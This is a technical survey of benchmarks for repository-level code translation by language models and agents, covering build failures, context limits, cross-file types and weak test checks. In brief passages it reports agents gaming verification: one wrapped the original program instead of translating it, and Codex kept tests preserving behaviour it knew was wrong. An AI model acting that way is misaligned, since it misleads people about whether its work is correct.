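Claude did best, but about 72% of its attempts failed before any tests could run. The translations that did build passed an average of about 58% of their tests (16.5 divided by 28.33).

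Claude's results were also inconsistent. Its Success@1, Success@2 (10.33%) and Success@3 together show how often it repeated a success. Of the 12 projects it translated correctly at least once, it succeeded with three in all three rounds, four in two rounds and five in only one.

Translations of longer and more complex projects failed more often. But the average project had only 3,431 tokens, and most of the models could take in 128,000 at once, so input length limits can explain few of the failures.

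The models then had five rounds of debugging. In each round, a model received the error messages and the Java files, and rewrote the faulty file. GPT-4o improved the most, with Success@1 rising from 4% to 21% and Success@3 from 8% to 34%. Its role in drafting the tests may have helped it a little, although every model saw the same tests. After debugging, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's translations built for 54.86% of the projects and passed all the tests for 17.71%, so about two-thirds of the translations that built failed at least one test.

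### Five types of error

Wang and colleagues sorted the errors into five types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | `pom.xml` doesn't set the Java version, so Maven assumes Java 5, which the installed version of Java no longer supports |
| Limited understanding of the project | A class has two methods with the same name and parameter types |
| Incomplete output | A file stops partway through a series of definitions of physical units |
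| Language features | The code tries to create an object directly from an abstract class, which Java doesn't allow |
| Encoding | The code prints an emoji, but the build uses US-ASCII, which has no emoji |

All five examples prevent the project from compiling. The first and last have little to do with translating code, and a line in `pom.xml` would fix each of them. Configuration errors also include libraries that don't exist and libraries that the Java code imports but `pom.xml` doesn't list. The analysis gives examples of each type but no counts, so it doesn't show how many of the failed builds had correct Java code and a faulty `pom.xml`.

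Zhang and colleagues, who designed the TransRepo-Bench skeletons, criticise RepoTransBench for focusing on whether a project builds, because this shows little about partial success. The criticism is mostly fair. The average pass rate gives partial credit once a project builds, but a project that fails to build because of one missing import scores the same as an empty folder.

Ou and colleagues object that whole-repository tasks were so far beyond existing models that the results gave developers little guidance. The objection was reasonable for the first-attempt scores in 2024, when the smallest Llama model didn't build a single project. The scores after debugging showed clearer differences between the models.

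### The journal version of RepoTransBench

Most methods for translating repositories have been tried on only one pair of languages, which Ibrahimzada and colleagues attribute to the engineering work that each new pair requires. The first version of RepoTransBench also covered only one pair. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a much larger version in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, with 1,897 projects and 13 language pairs. They also introduced RepoTransAgent, a general framework for translating repositories with agents. Of the several methods they tested with different models, the best succeeded on 32.8% of the tasks.

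The new version has different projects, languages and methods, so the rise from 7.33% to 32.8% does not measure progress on the same test. The direction of translation makes a particularly large difference. Statically typed languages, such as Java, fix the type of each variable before the program runs, while dynamically typed languages, such as Python, check types as it runs. Success rates were between 45% and 63% from statically to dynamically typed languages, but below 10% in the other direction.

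The overall score therefore depends heavily on how many tasks go in each direction. The first version included only Python to Java, which belongs to the harder group. GPT-4o scored 21% on it after debugging, more than double the rate for that group in the journal version, so the two versions must differ in more than the choice of languages.

Part of the gap probably comes from having to supply missing types, as with single functions, but here the types must agree across the whole project. Java's stricter checking probably contributes too, and may also explain the ClassEval-T scores. A successful translation into Python may contain wrong names that would stop a Java project from building.

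The paper was complete by the end of 2025, so its experiments don't include the stronger coding agents that companies released in 2026.

### ParEval-Repo: scoring build files separately

*ParEval-Repo* (Davis, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) measured how much build files contribute to translation failures. The benchmark covers high-performance computing, which includes scientific simulations and other programs that need very fast computers. Many of these programs run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once.

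The programs stay in C or C++. What changes is the programming model, the system that a programmer uses to divide work among processors. There are three pairs:

- CUDA to OpenMP offload. CUDA is NVIDIA's own system for its GPUs. With OpenMP, the programmer adds instructions that a compiler can adapt to GPUs from different companies.
- CUDA to Kokkos, a C++ library that also lets the same code run on different GPUs.
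- OpenMP threads to OpenMP offload, which moves the work from an ordinary processor to a GPU.

The benchmark has six applications. All of them have a CUDA version, and four also have an OpenMP version for ordinary processors, which gives 16 tasks.

| Application | Lines | Files | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoXOR | 109 | 2 | Written for the benchmark |
| microXORh | 127 | 3 | Written for the benchmark |
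| microXOR | 133 | 4 | Written for the benchmark |
| SimpleMOC-kernel | 780 | 6 | Simplified model of a nuclear reactor program |
| XSBench | 2,449 | 9 | Simplified model of a nuclear reactor program |
| llm.c | 3,039 | 7 | Program for training language models |

The three smallest applications all set each cell in a grid to 1 if exactly one of its four neighbours is 1, and to 0 otherwise. They differ in how many files the code occupies: microXORh moves the GPU code into a header file, and microXOR moves it into a second source file.

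Every task also requires a new build file. For OpenMP offload, the model has to write a Makefile with the right compiler options for the GPU. For Kokkos, it has to replace the Makefile with a `CMakeLists.txt`, the equivalent file for the build tool CMake, and connect the project to the Kokkos library. *SWE Refactor Bench* treats a change of build tool as a migration task in itself.

Davis and colleagues score each translation twice. The "code-only" score uses the model's source code with a build file that the researchers wrote, and the "overall" score uses the same code with the model's own build file. If a model makes 20 attempts at a task, and 12 pass with the researchers' build file but only 4 with the model's, then 8 attempts contained working code that failed because of the build file. An ordinary repository-level score would count those 8 the same as attempts with bad code.

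A translation counts as correct only if it passes the application's tests and runs on the GPU. Without the GPU requirement, a program could pass by doing all its calculations on the CPU. The benchmark also reports build@1, the chance that one attempt compiles.

Overall scores were consistently much lower than code-only scores, so build files were a serious obstacle, though not the only one. No combination of model and method correctly translated any application larger than microXOR, which has 133 lines. Kokkos was especially hard, and models struggled to write Kokkos code that compiled even with the researchers' `CMakeLists.txt`. Apart from CMake setup errors, the most common problems were undeclared names and function calls whose arguments didn't match the function's parameters.

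Size was a poor predictor of difficulty among the smallest applications. When Llama 3.3 translated CUDA to OpenMP offload one file at a time, its code-only success rate was 76% on microXORh but 20% on nanoXOR, which is simpler. A result on one tiny program is therefore weak evidence of how well a model translates code.

Davis and colleagues chose applications without public translations into the target programming models, so that a language model couldn't have memorised the answer. They deliberately made an exception for XSBench, which has public versions in both OpenMP and Kokkos, but no language model translated it correctly.

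Davis and colleagues also tested SWE-agent, on only one pair of programming models, and none of its translations passed. The SWE-agent software automatically replaces tabs with spaces. This is harmless in most Python files, but commands in a Makefile normally have to start with a tab, so SWE-agent broke the Makefiles it edited, however well the language model had written them.

They also propose a measure of cost, the expected number of tokens per correct translation:

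E = average tokens per attempt / pass@1

If an attempt uses 10,000 tokens and one attempt in four succeeds, a correct translation takes 40,000 tokens on average. With o4-mini, the cheapest commercial model by this measure, a correct translation of one of the small applications cost between 3 and 5 cents. This cost cannot be calculated for the larger applications, because their pass@1 was zero.

### What has changed since

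ParEval-Repo tested five small or inexpensive models released between May 2024 and April 2025. Its own two methods did not let the models see and correct compiler errors. Both conditions matter a great deal for build files, where one wrong option can break the build but the error message often shows the cause.

*ParaCodex* (Kaplan, Bitan et al., 2026) tested agents that could compile and run their code. The agents used GPT-5.1-Codex-mini to translate four small programs from CUDA to OpenMP offload. Both a plain Codex agent and the researchers' more structured version did well, whether they were given a fixed build file or had to set up the build themselves. This is good evidence that agents can now handle build files for small programs, but it is weaker evidence for larger ones. In a separate test on non-parallel code, the researchers excluded two programs because their multiple files made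 them too complex.

Evidence from larger projects comes from a task related to translation, building a complete repository from a specification. In the *Zero2Repo* (2026) benchmark, agents start with an empty folder, write their own packaging and build files, and never see the tests. The benchmark then copies the result to a fresh, offline environment and runs the tests there. The strongest agent solved 15 of 17 tasks and passed at least 96% of the tests on each of the other two. Writing a working build file is much the same job in this task as in translation.

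Researchers have also begun to use agents to migrate full scientific applications. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes moving NICAM, an atmospheric model, from Fortran to Kokkos. It cites similar work on FESOM2, an ocean model, and ORB5X, a plasma simulation. These applications are far more demanding than those in ParEval-Repo. But people tend to publish migrations that worked, so case reports can't replace a benchmark for estimating how often agents fail.

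### What the selection filters leave out

RepoTransBench calls itself a "real-world" benchmark. Its projects are real, in that programmers wrote them for their own purposes and other people use them, but they represent only the kinds of projects that pass the benchmark's filters.

The package blacklist has the largest effect on what the projects do. Python is especially popular for machine learning and data analysis, but many projects in those fields depend on PyTorch, scikit-learn or matplotlib and are therefore excluded. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them, because a model would otherwise have to recreate a huge library in Java. But a company translating such a project would have to find a substitute, write one, or keep part of the system in Python, and RepoTransBench doesn't test how well a model would handle that choice.

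The blacklist may also help explain why the projects are so small, because programs that do more are more likely to use an excluded package.

The requirement for passing tests excludes a different group of projects. Old programs that a team wants to replace often have few tests, or tests that no longer run. The filter probably also removes projects whose tests need a database server, special hardware or an account with an online service. According to Anthropic's guide to large code migrations, a team first needs a way to judge the old and new code on equal terms, because otherwise it can't tell when the migration is finished. A team whose code has no tests therefore has to create some before it starts translating. Repository-level benchmarks don't measure that work because their designers have already done it.

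Li and colleagues excluded programs with graphical interfaces from RepoMod-Bench, and such programs are probably scarce in RepoTransBench too. RepoTransBench has no rule against them, but few are likely to meet its testing requirement because a program that mainly draws windows and responds to clicks is hard to test automatically.

ParEval-Repo has a different bias, towards programs with much less accumulated history than a simulation that scientists have been extending for decades. Davis and colleagues avoided programs with public translations, which reduced the risk of memorisation. But three of their six applications are exercises written for the benchmark, two are simplified stand-ins for larger simulations, and they trimmed the sixth.

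A team can use these filters to judge whether a published score applies to its own software. A small, well-tested Python library that mostly uses the standard library resembles the projects in RepoTransBench. The filters would have excluded a desktop program with no tests or a data-analysis system built on scikit-learn, so a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that either would be easy to migrate.

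## Long context and cross-file dependencies

Large projects are hard to translate for at least two reasons. The code may not fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. The model's decisions, such as what to call a function and what type it returns, also have to agree across files. A model can make inconsistent decisions even when the whole project fits in its context window.

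### How much code fits

The projects in the first version of RepoTransBench average about 9.7 tokens per line. The table applies that rate to larger projects. Two rows come from *f2x50* (Surana and Srinivasan, 2026), a benchmark of 50 public Fortran projects for translation into any language.

| Project | Lines | Tokens (approximate) | 128,000-token windows filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoTransBench, average | 352 | 3,431 | 0.03 |
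| RECODEAGENT test projects, average | 1,975 | 19,000 | 0.15 |
| f2x50, median | 20,180 | 200,000 | 1.5 |
| RepoMod-Bench, largest | 211,000 | 2.1 million | 16 |
| f2x50, largest | 1,571,444 | 15 million | 120 |

These are rough estimates, because languages differ in tokens per line and f2x50 counts comments and blank lines.

The translation also takes up space in the context window. If it is as long as the source, a 128,000-token window can hold both for a project of up to about 6,600 lines. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has a window of 1.05 million tokens, according to Amplifying, a website that lists models and their prices. That is enough to hold both for a project of up to about 54,000 lines, which would cover 10 of the 21 projects in RepoMod-Bench.

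A coding agent can open files as it needs them and replace earlier parts of its work with a summary when the context window fills up, so it doesn't have to hold everything at once. But the summary may omit something a later file needs, such as whether a function returns a number or text. *CodeMeepo* points out that models also become less accurate when the relevant material is buried in a longer context.

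A project can fit in a model's context window and still be translated badly. Ibrahimzada and colleagues tested their multi-agent translation system, RECODEAGENT, on 118 projects that would fill an average of only 15% of a 128,000-token window. Two simpler agents passed 25.3% and 24.1% of the tests, while RECODEAGENT passed 86.5%. Before translating, RECODEAGENT writes a design, a list of matching names in the two languages and a skeleton of the new project. Removing the agent that plans the work and writes the skeleton reduced the pass rate by about 25%.

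### Dependency order and cycles

A translator that works through a project piece by piece usually starts with the code that depends on nothing else. In the project that finds a middle score, `middle_score` calls `half`, so `half` comes first. When the model then translates `middle_score`, its input can include the finished Java method, `Numbers.half`, which takes and returns an `int`. In the opposite order, the model would have to predict that method's name and types.

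Wang and colleagues sorted the Python files in RepoTransBench this way before giving them to the models. ORBIT does the same with individual C functions.

No such order exists if two pieces of code depend on each other. In Java, for example, a `Customer` class can create an `Account` while `Account` creates a `Customer`. Here is a literal Python translation, with one class per file.

```python
# customers.py
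from .accounts import Account

class Customer:
    def open_account(self):
        return Account()
```

```python
# accounts.py
from .customers import Customer

class Account:
    def add_holder(self):
        return Customer()
```

This program stops with an error as soon as another file imports `customers.py`. The first line of `customers.py` makes Python load `accounts.py`, which tries to import `Customer` before it exists. Moving this second import inside `add_holder` solves the problem, because Python then runs it only when something calls the method.

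An earlier system, *AlphaTrans* (Ibrahimzada, Ke and colleagues, 2024), translates Java projects into Python and makes this same repair. It ignores the calls that close a loop and orders the methods by the remaining calls. It can do this safely because it creates a skeleton first, so a method can call another by its correct name even if the other's body is still empty.

### Types that bind later files

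An early choice of type restricts every file that uses it. In the shop example, the Rust `Account` stores its balance as an `i64`, a 64-bit whole number. Suppose the translator had chosen the 32-bit type `i32`. The function `can_pay` compares the balance with a price of type `i64`, which wouldn't compile without a conversion. The translator could add a conversion wherever the two types are used together, or change `Account` and the files that already use it. It could also use `i32` throughout, which would compile but couldn't store a balance above about $21.5 million.

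To avoid this mistake, the model has to consult the Rust code it has already written. Putting the whole Python project in the context window wouldn't be enough, because the Python code doesn't show which Rust type the model chose.

AlphaTrans chooses Python equivalents for the types in a whole Java project before translating any methods. The ten projects in its evaluation use 1,797 types, 882 of which come from outside the projects. A language model found working Python equivalents for 738 of these, and the researchers translated the other 144 by hand. They also improved some of the model's choices. For example, the model had translated Java's `File` as `str`, Python's text type, which works for code that only needs a file's path. The researchers changed it to `pathlib.Path` because `str` has no methods for handling files.

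A translator can also keep a record of its decisions. *SpeC2Rust* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates C projects one Rust file at a time, in dependency order. After each file, the system adds the new types, fields and function signatures to a registry, which it consults when writing later files. For example, one of the projects, a small compiler called c4, uses a global pointer to keep its place in the source text. The Rust version stores this position in a field of a `C4` type, and the system can look up the field's exact name when writing later files. All eight projects in the evaluation compiled and passed their original tests, although this doesn't show how much the registry contributed.

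Planning shared types in advance may matter less than checking the result. *Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates C++ projects into Rust, deciding on common data structures and error handling before it writes any functions. Its translations passed 91.9% of the tests on seven projects, compared with 69.5% for Claude Code using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But most of the improvement came from a later step, which compares the Rust code's behaviour with the source's and sends mistakes back for repair.

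### AlphaTrans: how one fault blocks many tests

The main model in the 2024 AlphaTrans experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, had a context window of 16,384 tokens, of which it could generate at most 4,096. To work within these limits, AlphaTrans split the ten Java projects into 17,874 fragments, mostly single methods and parts of tests. Each prompt contained one fragment, its surrounding code and the translations of the methods it calls.

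Python could parse 96.4% of the translated fragments. Finding out whether they worked was much harder. A test in these projects calls three methods directly on average, but those call others, and 27 methods run in total. If each method has an independent probability p of being correct, and any faulty method makes the test fail, then

P(test passes) = p^27

If each method has a probability p = 0.99 of being correct, the test passes 76% of the time. With p = 0.95, it passes 25% of the time. Real faults aren't independent, and Ibrahimzada and colleagues found that a fairly small number of faulty fragments caused most of the crashes. The formula still shows why the pass rate can be low when most of the code is correct.

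The researchers checked the same translations in two ways. First, they kept the project in Java, replaced one method at a time with its Python translation, and ran the Java tests. This confirmed the translations of 24.5% of the 4,654 methods in the applications. Then they ran translated tests on the assembled Python projects, where only 2.9% of the methods passed every test that reached them. The original tests run 57% of the methods, but the translated tests never reached about three-quarters of those, probably in many cases because the tests had already crashed.

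To reduce this problem, AlphaTrans splits each test into a series of fragments, each adding one method call to the one before. Among tests that would otherwise simply have failed, 62% of the fragments passed, which helped developers find the faulty call. But the average fragment still ran about 22 methods.

Two developers then repaired the translations of four projects until all the tests passed.

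| Project | Application methods | Methods run per test fragment | Fragments passed before repair | Hours to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons FileUpload | 192 | 3.5 | 63.4% | 5.5 |
| Commons CSV | 235 | 52.6 | 0% | 30 |
| Commons CLI | 273 | 34.3 | 10.1% | 11 |
| Commons Validator | 646 | 11.7 | 11.7% | 34 |

Commons CSV has fewer methods than Commons CLI but took nearly three times as long to repair. Ibrahimzada and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many calls between its methods. Four projects are too few to separate this cause from others, such as differences between the developers. FileUpload may also have been quick to repair because its tests run only 13% of its methods.

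Switching AlphaTrans to GPT-4o, a stronger model with a 128,000-token window, raised the share of methods with confirmed behaviour only from 25.1% to 28.0%. This is weak evidence about the value of a larger window, because AlphaTrans still gave GPT-4o one fragment at a time and 43% of the methods had no tests. Systems have since improved. In October 2026, *CodeMeepo* reported passing 1,166 of 1,180 tests in its Java-to-Python evaluation.

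### RepoMod-Bench: projects of up to 211,000 lines

Li and colleagues released RepoMod-Bench in February 2026 to test agents on much larger projects. It has 21 projects in eight languages, with 1.6 million lines of code and 11,616 hidden tests. The agents had four hours per project and could download packages from the internet. In an early trial, one agent often wrapped the original program, so the researchers explicitly banned wrapping.

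The evaluation covered Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Each model ran in its developer's tool (Claude Code or Codex CLI) and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Each of the four model-tool combinations attempted each project once. The table shows average pass rates for small projects (under 10,000 lines), medium projects (10,000 to 50,000) and large ones.

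| Agent and model | Small | Medium | Large | All projects | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 79.1% | 19.7% | 48.2% | 38.5 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 66.9% | 16.8% | 43.0% | 16.4 |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 56.9% | 20.3% | 42.0% | 21.6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 64.5% | 4.3% | 30.4% | 20.3 |
| Average | 91.3% | 66.9% | 15.3% | 40.9% | 24.2 |

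Li and colleagues describe the groups as having 3, 7 and 11 projects, but their averages match only groups of 3, 6 and 12. The averages count `ledger`, a 50,000-line accounting program, as large instead of medium. Counting it as medium would make the medium average 58.4% and the large average 16.0%, so scores fall from medium to large projects either way.

Only one of the 84 translations failed to build. Build failures were the main obstacle in the first RepoTransBench experiments, but these agents could run the build and fix errors themselves. The scores on large projects show that a successful build was poor evidence of a complete translation.

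Scores depended on the agent as well as the model. GPT-5.2 scored 12.6 percentage points higher in OpenCode than in Codex CLI, with a clear advantage on large projects. The difference between the two Claude agents is less convincing. Claude Code led OpenCode by about 6 points, but by only about 2 when `tokei`, a line-counting program, is excluded. OpenCode's translation of `tokei` had one serious bug.

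### Four kinds of failure

Li and colleagues identified four common kinds of failure, with examples but no counts.

A single bug can make a translated program fail nearly every test. In the `tokei` translation, the agent wrote 3,241 lines of Go, but the program's line count was off by one, so 96% of the tests failed. In the translation of `charcoal-cli`, a tool for working with Git, a syntax error in one Python string prevented the program from starting. That translation scored 0.5%, while another agent's version scored 99.5%.

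Agents sometimes stopped before translating the whole program. Codex CLI wrote 1,059 lines for `hugo`, a website generator with 122,000 lines of source code. For `taskwarrior`, a task manager, agents typically translated 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. The OpenCode agent with Claude wrote 4,773 lines for `ledger`, covering basic accounting but omitting most reports.

Some repositories rely on parts of Go's ecosystem that don't match Rust's. `gitleaks` searches code for passwords and other secrets using regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Go and Rust support slightly different patterns, so some that work in the original fail silently in the translation. Both GPT-5.2 agents scored below 6% on `gitleaks`. In `hugo`, agents had to reproduce Go's own page template system, and the best agent scored 46%.

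Agents failed on some programs because they lacked domain knowledge. The calculator `qalculate` can manipulate algebraic expressions, but no agent wrote more than a basic arithmetic calculator, and the best score was 19.5%. For `prettier`, which formats code, Codex CLI wrote a program that returned its input unchanged.

The last two explanations are debatable. Li and colleagues describe the differences in `gitleaks` as a genuine barrier to translation, yet both Claude agents scored above 90% on it. A lack of mathematical knowledge is also an odd explanation for the `qalculate` scores, because the agents had the full source code of its algebra system. Specialist knowledge would help them understand that code, but they could have translated more of it than they did. Some of these failures may have happened because the agents stopped early.

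In an earlier trial on ten projects, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code five sessions per project, each continuing from the previous session's code. The average score rose from 66.6% to 77.6%, but most of the gain came from `tokei`, which rose from 7.6% to 96.4%. The other nine projects gained 2.4 points on average, and `taskwarrior` rose only from 19.9% to 21.1%. Extra sessions could fix a serious bug, but the agent still left most of the missing commands untranslated.

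### Does size explain the scores?

Li and colleagues conclude that source size is the strongest predictor of difficulty. Across all 21 projects, larger ones usually scored lower, with a rank correlation of -0.81 between size and average score. A correlation of -1 would mean scores always fell as size increased, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. Among the 12 largest projects, however, the correlation is only -0.24.

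Some projects of nearly the same size had very different scores.

| Project | Purpose | Languages | Lines | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `jmespath` | Searching JSON data | Go to Rust | 19,300 | 100% |
| `httpie-xh` | Sending web requests | Python to Rust | 19,200 | 35% |
| `wabt` | WebAssembly tools | C++ to Rust | 54,800 | 36% |
| `taskwarrior` | Managing tasks | C++ to Rust | 55,300 | 10% |
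| `pdfcpu` | Processing PDF files | Go to Rust | 160,000 | 21% |
| `uncrustify` | Tidying code layout | C++ to Rust | 162,000 | 0% |

Subject matter probably explains some of these differences. The large projects include programs for formatting code, typesetting web pages and doing algebra, while the smaller ones include two simple web services. A program's tests also matter, because a small mistake can cause a failure if a test compares every space in the output, as it may for a code formatter.

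The large and smaller projects also differ in language. Eight of the 12 large projects are in C or C++, compared with one of the nine smaller ones. Agents translated three of the smaller projects into Python, but none of the large ones. So the benchmark's results can't be used to separate the effect of size from the effect of translating C++ into Rust.

The four-hour limit is an unlikely explanation, because agents usually stopped with most of their time left. Given the average times, at most three of Claude Code's runs and one run by each of the other agents could have lasted four hours. That makes at most 6 of the 84 runs, whereas 48 runs were on large projects.

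The exact averages are unreliable because there were few projects and attempts. One zero, from Codex CLI on a 762-line task manager, accounts for nearly all of the small projects' shortfall from 100%. Scores also vary between runs. Claude Code's first attempt at `tokei` scored 7.6% in the earlier trial and 87.2% in the main experiment, although the settings differed. Still, no large project averaged above 37%, so the low scores on large projects aren't due to one or two bad runs.

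The agents' scores are better evidence that agents in early 2026 left large translations unfinished than that they could not keep them consistent. Li and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is keeping a coherent understanding of thousands of connected files, but the examples of stopping early don't fit this explanation well. A 4,773-line translation is about 47,000 tokens, which fits in any of these models' context windows, and the agents often stopped before they had written enough code for consistency to become the main difficulty.

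A better test would measure dependencies separately from size. Yao and colleagues use a simple measure, cohesion, when dividing C projects into modules:

cohesion = calls within the module / (calls within the module + calls to or from other modules)

A module's cohesion is the share of its calls that are internal, so a module with 30 internal calls and 10 external ones has a cohesion of 0.75, whatever its length. Surana and Srinivasan grouped their Fortran projects by a combination of size, connections between modules and advanced language features. The groups overlap in size, so researchers could use them to compare projects of similar length but different complexity.

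### Evidence from newer systems

RepoMod-Bench appears to have no published scores for newer models, so its results describe agents that are about a year old. In more recent work on building projects from scratch, scores still fall as projects get larger. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) reports that the average score of 13 models fell from 0.393 on projects with about 6 modules to 0.038 on those with about 119. The score for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 0.543 to 0.104. The strongest agent in *Zero2Repo*, by contrast, solved most of its tasks. Neither benchmark gives the agent a source program to follow, so both provide only indirect evidence about translation.

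The Fortran projects in f2x50 are closer to the task. Surana and Srinivasan describe an earlier comparison of five ways to translate them into Python. These differed mainly in whether the translation contained a working version of the tested code at all, and less in whether its answers were accurate. This resembles the missing commands in `taskwarrior`. In a trial of the benchmark's scoring software, archived Python translations gave the right result on 436 of 561 checks. But these checks run only a small part of the 6.57 million lines, so they don't show that whole projects work. Two of them, for example, only calculate the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle.

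*CodeMeepo* addresses unfinished translations. It divides a project into milestones that depend only on earlier ones, and reruns the earlier tests as it proceeds. An agent that can't edit the code then compares the source with the translation and lists anything missing or left as a placeholder. Each gap becomes a new milestone, and a rule-based program decides when the work is finished. On a background program used in production, *CodeMeepo* passed all 105 tests, while RECODEAGENT passed 53 with the same model. Developers have also completed large production ports with AI, so the RepoMod-Bench scores don't show the limit of what agents can do now.

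## Comparing behaviour across two languages

A function's tests are easy to move to another language because they only call that function and check the result. A project's unit tests are harder because they refer to its internal functions and types by name, and a good translation may rename, merge or drop some of them. In the `LTRE` project, for example, a C test that called `nfa_get_size` would need rewriting for a Rust version that names the function `len`. A test of a C function that frees memory may have nothing to call in Rust.

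In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026), the agent that translates the tests has instructions to leave out any C test whose function or type has no Rust equivalent. This removes tests that no longer apply, but it also removes tests for functions that the translator mistakenly omitted, so those omissions don't lower the pass rate.

### Three ways to check a translation

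| Method | Strengths | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests ported to the target language | They check internal functions and show which one is wrong | Whoever ports them may drop or weaken some, or match the wrong names |
| Tests at a boundary that both programs share | The same tests run on both versions, and the translator can reorganise the code | They reach internal code only indirectly, and a failure says little about its cause |
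| Outputs recorded from the original program | Nobody has to work out the expected results, so thousands of inputs are cheap | They cover only the inputs that someone chose, and they preserve the original's bugs |

The shared boundary can be a command line, a web interface or a C library interface. A C library interface works because a Rust library can offer functions with the same names and types as the C original, so one test program can call either version. However, C passes data through raw pointers, so the Rust code needs some unsafe operations at the boundary even if the rest of it is safe.

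Recorded outputs are easiest to use at such a boundary because printed text needs no conversion. A tester who records the contents of a C data structure has to convert it before comparing it with a Rust one. Programs whose output depends on the time or on random numbers need extra care, because even the original may produce different output from one run to the next.

### Faults that translators' own checks missed

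*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. For eleven of them, the original C and the translated Rust were both public and runnable. Hassnain ran both versions on the same generated inputs and compared every output.

All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 faults in 126 translations, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of those, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the fault.

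Each of the three methods let some faults through:

- Unit tests: a function in the C library `buffer` appends the first n characters of a text. The Rust version ignores n, so a request for one character of "hello" appends the whole word. The translation system, His2Trans, ran 14 tests of its own instead of the project's, and none of them called this function. The project's own test for it fails on the Rust version.
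- Command line: `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, but the Rust version from a system called C2SaferRust prints the last three lines. In the same set of programs, `head` loses the end of some files. One acceptance test used a file that triggers this loss but missed it, because it sent the output to a device that refuses all data.
- C library interface: in a program that calculates poker odds, an unfinished Rust function returns "true" for every card. SACTOR's test printed a failure message but ended with the code for success, and the check read only the code.
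- Recorded outputs: the system AdaTrans compared its translations of coding puzzles with a set of expected outputs. For 7 of 100 puzzles, the C program itself doesn't produce those outputs. Three of the faulty translations matched the expected outputs instead of the C.

More rigorous methods can fail too. The system VERT checked some translations with Kani, a tool that tries to prove that a property holds for every input within a limit. In the released version, the test code was set up so that Kani never reached the line comparing the two programs. One Rust translation passed even though it calculates n² instead of n(2n − 1), so for n = 3 it returns 9 instead of 15.

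Random tests also cover only the range of inputs that someone picks. Syzygy reported that its translated compression program had passed a million random tests, but every input had at least 10 characters. The tests therefore could not catch a difference on empty input, where the C version writes a closing block and the Rust version writes nothing.

Several of these systems date from 2024 and 2025, so the number of faults isn't a good guide to what current models produce. The weaknesses in the checks don't depend on the model. They were avoidable, because the checks that compared outputs fully rejected the faulty programs whenever an input exposed the fault. The count of 160 is probably too low, because the new tests caught only 20% to 91% of the bugs Hassnain planted in correct code, depending on the system.

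In 12 of the cases Hassnain counts as faults, the Rust version follows a bug fix or an expected output instead of the original C. A team might prefer to keep some of these changes.

### What happens when agents translate the tests

Planting bugs is also a standard way to measure the quality of a test suite. Each altered version of the program is called a mutant. A typical change reverses a comparison, swaps a plus for a minus or adds 1 to a number. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails, hangs or crashes when run on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill:

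mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that compiled

The Java version of `half` returns `Math.floorDiv(n, 2)`. One mutant changes the 2 to 3, and another changes it to 0. A test with n = 0 kills only the second, because dividing by zero crashes, while `Math.floorDiv(0, 3)` still gives the expected 0. This test's mutation score is 0.5. A test with n = 8 kills both mutants and scores 1, but it would also pass the incorrect translation `n / 2`. A high mutation score shows that tests catch small slips in the code, which are not always the mistakes that translators make.

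Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) used this measure to study test translation in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* They took 50 open-source C++ projects with human-written tests and made a Rust version of each. Three coding agents then received each C++ project, its tests and the Rust code, and translated the tests into Rust. The sample was fairly easy because the projects had no external libraries and 43 of them had at most 5,000 lines.

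| Measure | Human tests in C++ | Claude Code, Opus 5 | Cursor, Grok 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.559 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.489 |
| Share of edge cases tested | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.289 | 0.287 |
| Share of lines run | 0.747 | 0.651 | 0.638 | 0.612 |

To measure how well the tests covered edge cases, the researchers had another language model list unusual inputs that each project should handle, then counted how many the tests used.

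The translated tests had mutation scores about 8% to 13% lower than the originals on average. This comparison is slightly uneven because the C++ tests were run on bugs in C++ code and the Rust tests on bugs in Rust code. The translated tests caught fewer bugs than the human-written ones in 55% of the projects. That is close to an even split, so the size of the worst losses is more worrying. In one project, the score fell by nearly 70% with all three agents. The agents had similar scores on most projects, which suggests that switching agents would not solve the problem.

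Pasternak and colleagues also had the agents write tests from the Rust code alone. These suites nearly always caught at least as many planted bugs as the suites translated from C++.

But tests written this way can miss errors in a translation, because their expected results may come from the translated code. If a Java version of `half` returned -3 for -7, an agent could write a test that expects -3. Pasternak and colleagues found similar behaviour when they examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests for existing projects. In 11% of them, the agent kept a test with a poor standard of correctness, such as one that preserved behaviour the agent had recognised as wrong.

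An agent can avoid this problem by writing new tests for the original program. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes an experiment at Intel in which an agent using Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 small C libraries without seeing any translation. The tests call the C functions through the C library interface, so they also work on a Rust version with the same interface. On average, they covered 88% of the branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. The median cost was $4.20 per library.

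Translations made with feedback from these tests were as good as those made with feedback from expert-written tests. For a team with poor tests, this approach looks more promising than translating its existing tests. It won't suit every project, because it tests only code that the public functions can reach.

### A port that passed 2,621 unit tests and scored 0%

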